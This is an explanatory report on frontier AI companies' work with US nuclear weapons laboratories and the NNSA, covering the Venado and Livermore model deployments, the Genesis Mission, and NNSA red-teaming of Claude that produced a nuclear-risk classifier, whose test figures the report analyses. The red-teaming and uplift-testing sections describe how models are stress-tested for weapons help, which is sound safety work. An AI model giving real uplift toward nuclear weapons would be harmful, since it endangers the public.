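# Should frontier AI companies partner with nuclear weapons laboratories and agencies?

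## What have AI companies agreed to do with the US nuclear weapons laboratories?

Since 2024, several leading American AI companies have worked with the federal agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads and with the laboratories that design them. The companies provide frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In some of this work, government experts check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In the rest, laboratory scientists use the models for research. At Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, OpenAI's software now runs on a classified supercomputer.

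The Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. It builds and maintains US nuclear warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department that also works against nuclear proliferation and terrorism. The Defense Department operates the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry the warheads. It also runs nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, advise leaders and carry out an order to use nuclear weapons. A company that signs an agreement with a DOE laboratory is therefore not dealing with the organisation that would launch nuclear weapons.

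Three of the 17 national laboratories are weapons laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear parts of a warhead, and Sandia, based in Albuquerque, engineers most of the rest. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear explosive tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since. It now relies on stockpile stewardship, a programme that uses simulation and experiment to keep existing warheads reliable. The need for simulation is the main reason these laboratories own some of the world's largest computers.

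The laboratories also do a lot of science unrelated to weapons. Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* and met chemists who use AI to design targeted radiation treatments for cancer. Keating also noted critics' reply that the vast majority of the laboratory's budget still goes to weapons research. The Los Alamos National Laboratory news page lists items on Martian methane and neutron stars alongside one on the plutonium facility's most productive year. The NNSA has recently announced both a new re-entry body for a submarine-launched warhead and the removal of the last caesium blood irradiator from Lebanon, which was prompted by concern about loose radioactive material. We therefore can't learn much about how a company's model is used just from knowing that a weapons laboratory uses it. The work could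 be cancer chemistry or warheads, and often the same staff and machines serve both.

### Testing a model and supplying one

In safeguards testing, government experts examine a company's model for dangerous nuclear knowledge and help the company block its misuse. The experts red-team the model, deliberately trying to make it do harm, and look for uplift, the help a model gives someone towards a weapon beyond what that person could get without it. A company can't easily do this alone, since much of the knowledge needed to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one is secret. Anthropic has worked with the NNSA in this way, and together they built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into harmful and benign.

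In model supply, a company provides its model and laboratory staff use it in their own research, including classified research. The company gets a customer and feedback from unusually expert users.

People can consistently favour one of these and oppose the other. Someone who thinks the nuclear arsenal can't be justified may still want experts to check that a chatbot won't teach people how to design a bomb. A supporter of a strong arsenal may welcome AI at Los Alamos but doubt that chatbots add much to the danger of proliferation.

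OpenAI and Anthropic each do both kinds of work. Anthropic supplies Claude to Livermore. OpenAI supplies Los Alamos and has also worked with scientists there on safety, though in biology. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) describes a year of joint work on how bioscience researchers can use AI systems safely, considering both careless graduate students and malicious actors.

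### The companies loosen their rules

OpenAI's rules at the start of 2024 would have made a supply agreement with a weapons laboratory hard to defend. Until 10 January, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) showed that the company had rewritten the page without announcing the change. The new version removed the words "military and warfare", but told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example of what not to do.

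OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company changed the wording because it wanted universal principles that are easy to remember and apply. Felix added that the rule against developing or using weapons still applied to everyone, including the military. In a later email, Felix gave the more substantive reason that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security uses, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the new wording made it possible to discuss them.

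Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that the old policy had ruled out military work as such, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law, and developing weapons is often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept she expected the change to let OpenAI support military infrastructure so long as the work stayed outside "weapons development narrowly defined". She thought this distinction disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes the infrastructure around it. Felix's assurance and Suchman's worry are compatible. Both depend on how much "develop or use weapons" covers, which OpenAI did not define.

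Other companies moved in the same direction over the following year. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. The exceptions allowed uses such as lawful foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance. Anthropic said it could fit its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal authority. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, although its general terms forbade military and nuclear uses. It argued that America would be safer and richer if the world built on American open models rather than Chinese ones. Google went furthest in February 2025, when it removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI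 and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on national security.

### The OpenAI agreement of January 2025

OpenAI announced its agreement with the national laboratories on 30 January 2025, at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* described the deal as part of the company's effort to work with the administration.

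In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI committed to working with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share Venado, which was built in 2024 from about 3,500 Nvidia chips.

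In its announcement, OpenAI described the national laboratories' workforce, writing that they "host approximately 15,000 scientists". The next sentence restricts Venado to researchers from three laboratories. The Albuquerque Journal reported instead that up to 15,000 scientists would have access to Venado and its models. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos gave a figure for expected users.

OpenAI then listed six uses:

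- basic science
- the treatment and prevention of disease
- cybersecurity and the power grid
- energy
- the detection of biological, cyber and other threats
- fundamental mathematics and physics

OpenAI addressed nuclear weapons in a paragraph separate from the list. It described the laboratories' nuclear security programme as an effort to make nuclear war less likely and to keep nuclear materials and weapons secure around the world. The company called this use highly consequential and said supporting it was part of its commitment to national security. It set two conditions, "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations on AI safety with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances.

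That paragraph is the closest thing to public terms for the nuclear work. OpenAI's description of nuclear security fits the NNSA's work on proliferation and unsecured nuclear material very well. It fits the upkeep of American warheads only if one accepts that a reliable deterrent reduces the risk of war. Many people do accept that, but OpenAI did not make that argument. OpenAI also gave few details about the promised review. It did not identify the reviewers, who could be its own staff, laboratory staff or both. It gave no criteria and did not say whether the cleared researchers could veto a project or only advise on it.

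Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) published its own announcement the same day. It gave the purpose as "to conduct national security research" and said that Venado would move to a secure, classified network, which OpenAI's post did not mention. The laboratory did not discuss nuclear weapons, and its examples of what the partnership might achieve were nearly word for word OpenAI's six. Readers needed both announcements to learn that the model was going onto a classified machine and that nuclear security was among its intended uses.

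### Onto the classified network

In *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published that May, Los Alamos National Laboratory said it had always intended to move Venado to a secure network after an initial period of open research. Public accounts don't quite agree on when the move happened. Los Alamos wrote in May that Venado was moving and in late August that it had moved "earlier this year", while Vox put the move in August.

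In May 2025, according to Vox, OpenAI's representatives brought the weights of o3, a newer model than o1, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases under armed escort. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model without the company that made it. Most customers never get the weights and instead send questions over the internet to a company's servers. This was not possible for Venado because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Staff at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, typing questions much as anyone would with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that it was surprising "how fast people became dependent on it".

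None of the announcements discusses how carrying the weights in affects OpenAI's ability to monitor use. When customers use a model on a company's own servers, the company can watch for misuse and suspend an account. With the model on an isolated government machine, OpenAI presumably can't see the questions unless someone with a clearance shows them to it. If so, the promised review of use cases has to rely on people and documents, and is limited by the access the laboratories grant.

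On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the classified machine. The laboratory listed "studying plutonium aging" among the applications, along with guardrails against biological threats. Warhead cores are made of plutonium, which changes over decades, so the laboratories have to judge how long the cores will keep working. This is stockpile stewardship in the strict sense, and neither announcement in January had mentioned it. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, said the partnership would help the three laboratories with their "most pressing national security problems".

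Vox reported that the move cut off a number of open science projects already under way on Venado. Partly to make up for this, Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers for the summer of 2026, Mission and Vision, both designed for AI. One would serve weapons research and the other less secret work.

It is harder to establish which models run on Venado today. The January agreement allowed for any o-series model, and Los Alamos named o3 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published that December, describes the deployed models only as "advanced reasoning models". A later headline on the Los Alamos National Laboratory news page, marking one year of the partnership, reports increased use of "super intelligence models on Venado" without naming them. The plural suggests that other models run alongside o3 or have replaced it.

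### Claude at Livermore, and the Genesis Mission

Similar agreements came before and after the Venado agreement. Since May 2024, Sandia has run its own copy of ChatGPT in a separate portion of Microsoft's cloud so that employees can ask it sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes the laboratory as the first site in the nuclear security enterprise to give its employees a separate instance of a large language model.

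In July 2025, Livermore opened Anthropic's Claude to the whole laboratory of about 10,000 people, after a pilot and a March event at which about 3,200 staff saw it in use. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* lists "nuclear deterrence" first among the research areas that would benefit, ahead of energy and materials science, and mentions the analysis of nuclear simulations. Anthropic was more candid here than OpenAI had been in January. The arrangement also looks different from OpenAI's, since Claude for Enterprise is a commercial product with audit logs and access controls, and Anthropic did not report delivering the model's weights. The announcement was vague about secrecy, saying teams would share insights across projects "potentially spanning classified and unclassified" work.

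It is unclear whether Livermore's scientists can still use Claude. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all government agencies to stop working with Anthropic, after a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* named Livermore among the places affected, and the government's central purchasing agency ended its agreement with the company. By October DOE again listed Anthropic as a partner, but that is little evidence of whether Livermore has access to Claude.

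Those declared partners belong to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme led by DOE to speed up research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. On 18 December OpenAI and DOE signed a memorandum of understanding under the programme. The memorandum is a framework for sharing information, and OpenAI said that follow-on agreements would define and govern any projects. Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership at the same time, covering energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, which could affect all 17 laboratories. It cited its nuclear classifier, which involved safeguards testing, together with the Livermore rollout, which involved supplying a model, as past projects with DOE.

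The programme has grown quickly from an initial $320 million from DOE. By July 2026, more than 15 federal agencies were contributing, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Companies take part through a consortium that DOE set up in February 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), the consortium's members included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, which had by then committed more than $800 million in support.

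*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported a much larger sum in October. Eleven partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, $500 million from its rival AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, account for the remaining $700 million or so, but Wilkinson gives no separate figure for either company. Credits for a company's own product cost it less than the headline figure, and the company gains users who may stay. DOE has also encouraged these partnerships by requiring large research teams in one $293 million funding round to include a private partner.

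Most of the work the government advertises is civilian. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, reported that the two New Mexico laboratories would lead 13 projects, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. But civilian and weapons work are not fully separate. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle, as an early example of the Genesis Mission in practice. The three weapons laboratories and an NNSA plant in Kansas City developed the vehicle together. The NNSA, which led the project, says AI helped shorten the path from design to flight. It does not mention any company's model in that connection, and a company's membership in the consortium is not evidence that its software was used in the vehicle.

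### What the companies and laboratories have not disclosed

Nearly everything above comes from press releases and one reporter's escorted visit. The announcements of the Venado and Livermore deployments omit the price, duration and contract text. OpenAI named the other party only as "the U.S. National Laboratories", although a different contractor manages each of the three labs for the NNSA. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos listed approved uses in its announcements or mentioned any request rejected in the review.

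The most important undisclosed details are whether OpenAI's public rule against developing weapons applies on Venado or the agreement has its own rules, and whether the copy of o3 at Los Alamos refuses the nuclear questions that a public chatbot should refuse. Refusing them would limit the model's use to a weapons physicist, but answering them would make it more dangerous if the laboratory lost control of it. The need to keep the physics secret explains some of these omissions, but it hardly explains why the criteria for a review are unavailable. The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies were also hard to obtain. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue for the records.

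## Does testing models with the nuclear agency reduce the risk of weapons spreading?

US law makes it hard for an AI company to check its own model for nuclear danger. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts information about nuclear weapons in a special category called Restricted Data. DOE's *Restricted Data* defines this as all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Most official secrets become secret only when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born secret", as lawyers call it, even if the person who worked it out has no clearance and used only a public library.

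In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson apply this doctrine to AI models. They argue that a model whose output explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. Their precedent is a 1979 case about an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland wrote for *The Progressive* after interviewing scientists and officials. The government conceded that the science was publicly available but objected to Morland combining the concepts. A judge blocked publication. The government later dropped the case and the article appeared, so the ruling is a weak precedent, but the doctrine remains law.

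A tester needs to know the right answers. An engineer who doesn't know them can see that a model's answer is detailed and confident, but not whether it would work. A company employee who tried to write an answer key would be producing Restricted Data, and one without a clearance can't read the government's answer key. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has people who can legally know both the questions and the answers.

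### From red-teaming to a classifier

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic had used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare the model for government use. Anthropic believed the test was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and included a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity, so the public doesn't know whether Claude ever gave the testers a dangerous answer. The company planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

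After a year of these tests the two sides began to build something. In August 2025 Anthropic described the steps:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time, much as a spam filter labels email.
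3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign, then ran them all through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels. Anthropic refined the classifier and they repeated the cycle.

The first step is clever because the government keeps the physics to itself and gives the company a description of what to look for. The artificial prompts similarly let Anthropic avoid giving its users' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency. A spokesperson gave privacy as the reason in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, which reported that there were more than 300 prompts.

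Anthropic then deployed the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic as an "experimental addition" to its safeguards. It also said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, so that others could copy it.

### What the test results show

Anthropic reported that in the synthetic test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and that 96.2% of its labels were right. Anthropic concluded that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" and would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

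The figures don't support that much confidence. Anthropic did not publish the mix of harmful and benign prompts, but the three numbers are enough to infer it. The classifier had no false positives, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and got 3.8% of all prompts wrong, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) must have been harmful. That means about 220 of the roughly 300 prompts were harmful and only about 80 were benign. The classifier missed around a dozen of the harmful ones.

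Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 80 right (0.963^80). At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7%, or one benign conversation in 27. Even that bound assumes that real conversations resemble the artificial ones.

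A rate like that would matter a great deal because real attempts to get help with a bomb must be very rare. Nobody has published how rare. Assume, purely for illustration, that one in every 1,000 conversations on nuclear subjects is harmful. Among 100,000 such conversations, 100 would be harmful and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The number of false flags depends on the unknown rate:

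| Assumed false-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | about 3,700 | 97–98% |
| 1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 51% |

So even if the classifier wrongly flagged only one benign conversation in 1,000, about half its flags would be false. To show that the rate is that low, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a single error. A flag on its own is poor evidence against a user, but the classifier still helps reviewers a lot, because even in the worst row of the table, one flagged conversation in 40 is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all conversations.

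After the classifier was deployed, events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. To correct this, Anthropic used a second step, called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews many flagged conversations together. With that added context, the system correctly identified the exchanges as discussion of current events. This probably works best when a news story prompts many similar conversations, and less well for a single unusual one, such as a novelist's, which has no similar conversations to compare it with.

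Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real threats is weaker. Its one example of success in deployment involved its own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fair blind test of whether the software works on live traffic, but it is little evidence that the classifier would catch a patient adversary who splits a project into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic reported no case of a real user seeking a weapon.

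### Is there anything dangerous to catch?

Heidy Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks this testing is misconceived. She told Matthew Gault of WIRED in October 2025 that the classifier was a "magic trick" and "security theater". A model that never saw nuclear secrets in training has none to reveal. If the NNSA's experts probe such a model and find nothing alarming, they have learned about its training data, not about the quality of their tests. She also objects to companies' access to government data.

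Khlaaf had made a broader version of the argument before the classifier existed. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) said that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data, and that the policy debate's focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was "hypothetical". It called for attention to how militaries already use AI, such as for surveillance and choosing targets.

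Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, was less dismissive. He told WIRED that a model might help someone by combining information scattered across many public papers. But he wanted Anthropic to publish its risk model, its account of who might misuse Claude, for which part of the work, and how much difference it would make. In response to the criticism, Anthropic said it is preparing for future models more than guarding against present ones.

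Stephenson has the stronger argument on the narrow question of secrets. Morland's article synthesized public information, and the government still went to court over it. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976 and saw the government classify the result. If a student could do that, keeping secrets out of a model's training data offers little assurance. But Phillips didn't need a chatbot, and if determined people can already do the reading, a model may not help them much.

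On 1 May 2025, fourteen teams at Oak Ridge, a DOE laboratory that does not design weapons, spent a day using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models on problems in civil nuclear energy. Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models*, found the models very good at reviewing literature and spotting gaps in it, the ability that worries Stephenson. The models were much worse at completing a design. No team got production-ready code, and teams working with restricted simulation programs couldn't get usable input files however they phrased the request. The second failure fits Khlaaf's point about training data. But the teams had only one day, and models have become much better since, especially at programming.

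Her more general claim, that models can't go beyond their training data, has held up badly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) already cited models that had produced new proofs, chemical reaction mechanisms and algorithms. These examples strengthen Anthropic's case for preparing early, but they don't show how much any particular model would help with a weapon, which is what Stephenson asked Anthropic to explain.

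*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), published by Amazon, is the most direct attempt to measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's attack plans. The researchers recruited people with little or no relevant training to write such plans as an exercise, some with only a search engine and others with a pre-release frontier model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each writer had used. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help.

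The study found no material uplift in its nuclear part, although the experts rated about a quarter of the model-assisted nuclear plans as showing expert-level instruction. That instruction evidently didn't improve the plans. But the exercise was narrow. Participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain nuclear material and get it across a border. They didn't have to design a weapon, and weapon design is the knowledge that the NNSA guards most closely. The study also excluded anyone with more than two courses in nuclear science, so it is good evidence about amateurs planning to smuggle nuclear material but hardly any evidence about competent physicists.

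The same study did find material uplift for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Amazon then added targeted training data and filters, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This shows more clearly than anything Anthropic has published about its nuclear work that testing can reduce a risk. Amazon used outside specialists rather than the NNSA. An expert with ordinary university training can judge a plan for a radiological device, but the government's help is hardest to replace in nuclear weapon design.

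### Terrorists, states and fissile material

Building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material as well as knowledge. This material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, and no chatbot can supply it. Producing it takes large plants that inspectors and satellites have a good chance of finding, so a terrorist group would almost certainly have to steal or buy it. A model's advice would matter to such a group only if it helped the group get the material or if the group already had it. Getting the material is the hardest step, so Amazon's smuggling scenario was a sensible thing to test.

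A state, by contrast, can build the plants and has physicists, but it may lack experienced people and time before other countries notice. Allison and Herzog think AI could help with both. Much of weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists learn by doing and seldom write down. Allison and Herzog argue that language models may come to substitute for some of it, and they expect AI to help with producing fissile material as well as with the weapon. Another scholar, Montgomery, expects states to struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog acknowledge this view but reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people skilled in using it.

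They then model a race between concealment and detection. The index for a state's ability to conceal a weapons programme starts at 20, and the index for the world's ability to detect one starts at 50. Concealment improves smoothly with commercial technology, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. They convert the gap between the two into a probability of getting caught, and assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average. Over a decade, the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.17 if AI levels off, 0.26 if it improves steadily and 0.40 if capabilities double every seven months. Because the assumed rate is half an attempt per decade, the last figure means that about four in five attempts go undetected.

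If weak detection also leads more states to try, the figure for the fastest scenario rises to 1.44, which means a 76% chance of at least one secret success. A crash programme of better detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slow scenario. In the fast one, it barely helps even without those extra attempts (0.40 falls to 0.39), and there Allison and Herzog put more hope in export controls, limits on the spread of model weights and reducing states' desire for a bomb. They say the model is a way of structuring the problem, not a forecast. Its most doubtful assumption is that the ability to hide a weapons programme grows at the pace of AI progress, which won't happen if fissile material remains as conspicuous as it is now.

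Anthropic's classifier would do little to stop a state like this. It monitors only Claude, and a government with a secret programme has strong reason not to type its questions into an American company's product. The government could instead run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Zhang and Henderson note that filtering is extremely difficult for such models, and a developer can't recall one after release.

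The red-teaming may do more than the classifier to reduce the risk of weapons spreading. It gives the NNSA regular assessments of the best models by people who know what help would matter to a foreign weapons programme. A government that learned early of a dangerous jump in capability could tighten controls on model weights or look harder for hidden nuclear facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) recommends regular channels for AI developers, the national laboratories and outside experts to share this sort of information. The current arrangement is voluntary and rather fragile. President Trump's February 2026 order to stop working with Anthropic applied, on its face, to the NNSA as well.

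### Nuclear risk in the companies' own rules

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous model abilities would require stronger protection. Nuclear weapons have become less prominent in some of these frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic had a single threshold covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its September 2026 system card (a report on pre-release tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarised the models' risks against two weapons thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons.

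Another threshold in the card is somewhat relevant to states. It covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where this would be dangerous. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold.

OpenAI had made a similar choice earlier. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks but moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list for further research. Google DeepMind's framework, revised that September, kept all four kinds of weapon under one heading.

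Biology can reasonably come first, since a pathogen needs no enrichment plant and knowledge is a larger share of the difficulty. That priority is hard to reconcile with the prominence Anthropic gave its nuclear classifier in 2025. Even the higher-priority protections have had gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that its chemical and biological filters had not covered some of its traffic for eleven months. The nuclear classifier was a different system, but it also covered only part of Claude's traffic at first, and Anthropic has never said how much.

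## Does AI at the weapons laboratories serve nuclear security or the weapons programme?

OpenAI presented its support for the laboratories' nuclear work as a way to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. Los Alamos National Laboratory's list of uses for Venado, the supercomputer that runs OpenAI's models, included only one nuclear use, studying how plutonium ages. The trade newsletter ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos launches OpenAI models on Venado supercomputer* (2025) described the work as research "for the nation's nuclear weapons stockpile". In the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), Teresa Robbins, then the agency's acting head, gave a broader list of the agency's uses for AI: analysing diagnostic data, designing better experiments and running facilities better.

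None of these tasks involves securing nuclear material abroad. But "weapons work" covers both keeping old warheads reliable and designing new ones, and people who accept the first often oppose the second.

### Maintaining warheads without testing them

In a modern warhead, conventional explosives crush a hollow plutonium core, called a pit, to start a fission chain reaction, whose energy sets off a second stage. As the warhead ages, its plutonium decays, which damages the metal and leaves helium inside it, and its explosives and plastics degrade.

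Under stockpile stewardship, staff take some warheads apart each year and measure the parts. They put the measurements into simulation codes, large programs that solve the equations for how a weapon explodes. They check the codes against records of past nuclear tests and against new non-nuclear experiments, such as filming mock weapon materials with X-rays as they implode. The laboratory directors report to the government each year on the condition of the weapons, and the NNSA refurbishes or replaces parts as needed. Gary Grider of Los Alamos told Vox that staff can take a simulated weapon and "give it the disease that we want", then blow it up a thousand different ways.

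A language model such as OpenAI's o3 helps users of those codes write and repair software, search the literature, set up simulations and analyse the results, but it doesn't replace the codes. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating, who wrote the Vox report, said that staff are basically using ChatGPT to interface with the simulation systems and conduct experiments. Researchers also use AI to suggest new compounds and materials. We don't know how well the model does these tasks, because Los Alamos officials didn't let Keating put questions to it and his report describes no finished piece of weapons work that it contributed to.

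Los Alamos has also built URSA, an AI agent, meaning a program that carries out a series of steps by itself. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, described how URSA improved the design of an explosive charge at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026). It surveyed the literature, proposed designs and tested them in fast approximate simulations, and found charges whose jets penetrate further. Mason said the charge could be used for mining, and added, "Given this environment, that's what I'll say that it's for." The charge is not a nuclear device, and Mason didn't say which company's model URSA uses, but the example shows that AI already does some design work at Los Alamos.

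### Sorting the tasks

OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in the Genesis Mission, the federal AI research programme. According to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, seven of the 26 challenges DOE has published for the programme focus on nuclear weapons and national security. Three deal with threats from others: detecting a nuclear or radiological attack, tracing recovered material to its source, and searching satellite images and other data for signs of illicit nuclear activity. The other four concern the American arsenal: making old test records searchable, automating experiments, speeding up safety planning and production, and tightening the handoff from weapons designers to manufacturers.

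Mike Lang of the Los Alamos National Security AI Office told Vox that AI might also help find a high explosive that doesn't react when dropped, or components that are cheaper, easier and safer to make.

The table sorts these tasks by what they could contribute to. The judgements are approximate, and DOE has not said which company's model, if any, would do each Genesis task.

| Task | Prevents proliferation or nuclear terrorism | Maintains existing warheads | Could help design new ones |
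|---|---|---|---|
| Searching satellite images and other data | Yes | No | No |
| Detecting attacks and tracing material | Yes | No | No |
| Studying plutonium ageing | No | Yes | A little, if designers reuse old pits |
| Analysing test records and diagnostic data | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Designing and automating experiments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finding new explosives and components | No | Yes, as replacements | Yes |
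| Speeding the handoff from design to production | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of the work on the arsenal falls in both of the last two columns. A safer explosive can go into a refurbished warhead or a new one, and the same codes simulate both. The United States is already developing a new warhead, the W93, for submarine-launched missiles. The ban on testing limits designers, because the further a design departs from anything exploded before 1992, the less they can use the old test records to confirm that a simulation of it is right.

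Some people at Los Alamos want to use AI for more than maintaining existing weapons. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that an enemy's AI might find weaknesses in today's deterrent faster than the United States can fix them, since even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They think it safer to prepare a wide range of alternative ways to strike back, including options that the country developed but chose not to deploy, and add that "AI will help us find more". They don't say how many of these options would be nuclear. Two of the three worked at Los Alamos, and the third, Jason Pruet, had run its National Security AI Office. Although the paper is not a statement of policy, it strongly suggests that the laboratory's interest in AI goes beyond maintenance.

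### Why the laboratories want frontier models

The leaders' simplest argument is that AI speeds up scientific work. Mason calls AI a natural extension of computing, which the laboratories have always used for research and design. He also argues that scientific advances build on one another, so a small lead compounds over decades. He says the deterrent gave American technology time to pull ahead of the Soviet Union's during the Cold War, and that AI could help with both deterrence and technology.

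There is little public evidence for the speed-up so far. OpenAI's Kevin Weil said during a visit to Los Alamos that work which once took years could take months, but neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published a measurement from Venado. The best figures in Generous and colleagues come from specialised systems, such as a weather model that reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. Laboratories can build such tools without a supply agreement. Generous and colleagues argue that general models can combine ideas from distant fields and make thousands of attempts at a problem with little effort. That works best where answers are easy to check, and a new warhead design is hard to check because the decisive test is a nuclear explosion.

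China comes up often in this debate. In *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), Pruet said that AI may give nations a decisive advantage and that he felt "we're behind". But he was increasingly uncomfortable with seeing this as a traditional arms race, and thought that managing the risks might require new international agreements. Mason argues that the United States could be surprised, because other countries won't announce what AI has done for their weapons. He thinks it can learn what is possible only by pushing the tools as hard as it can.

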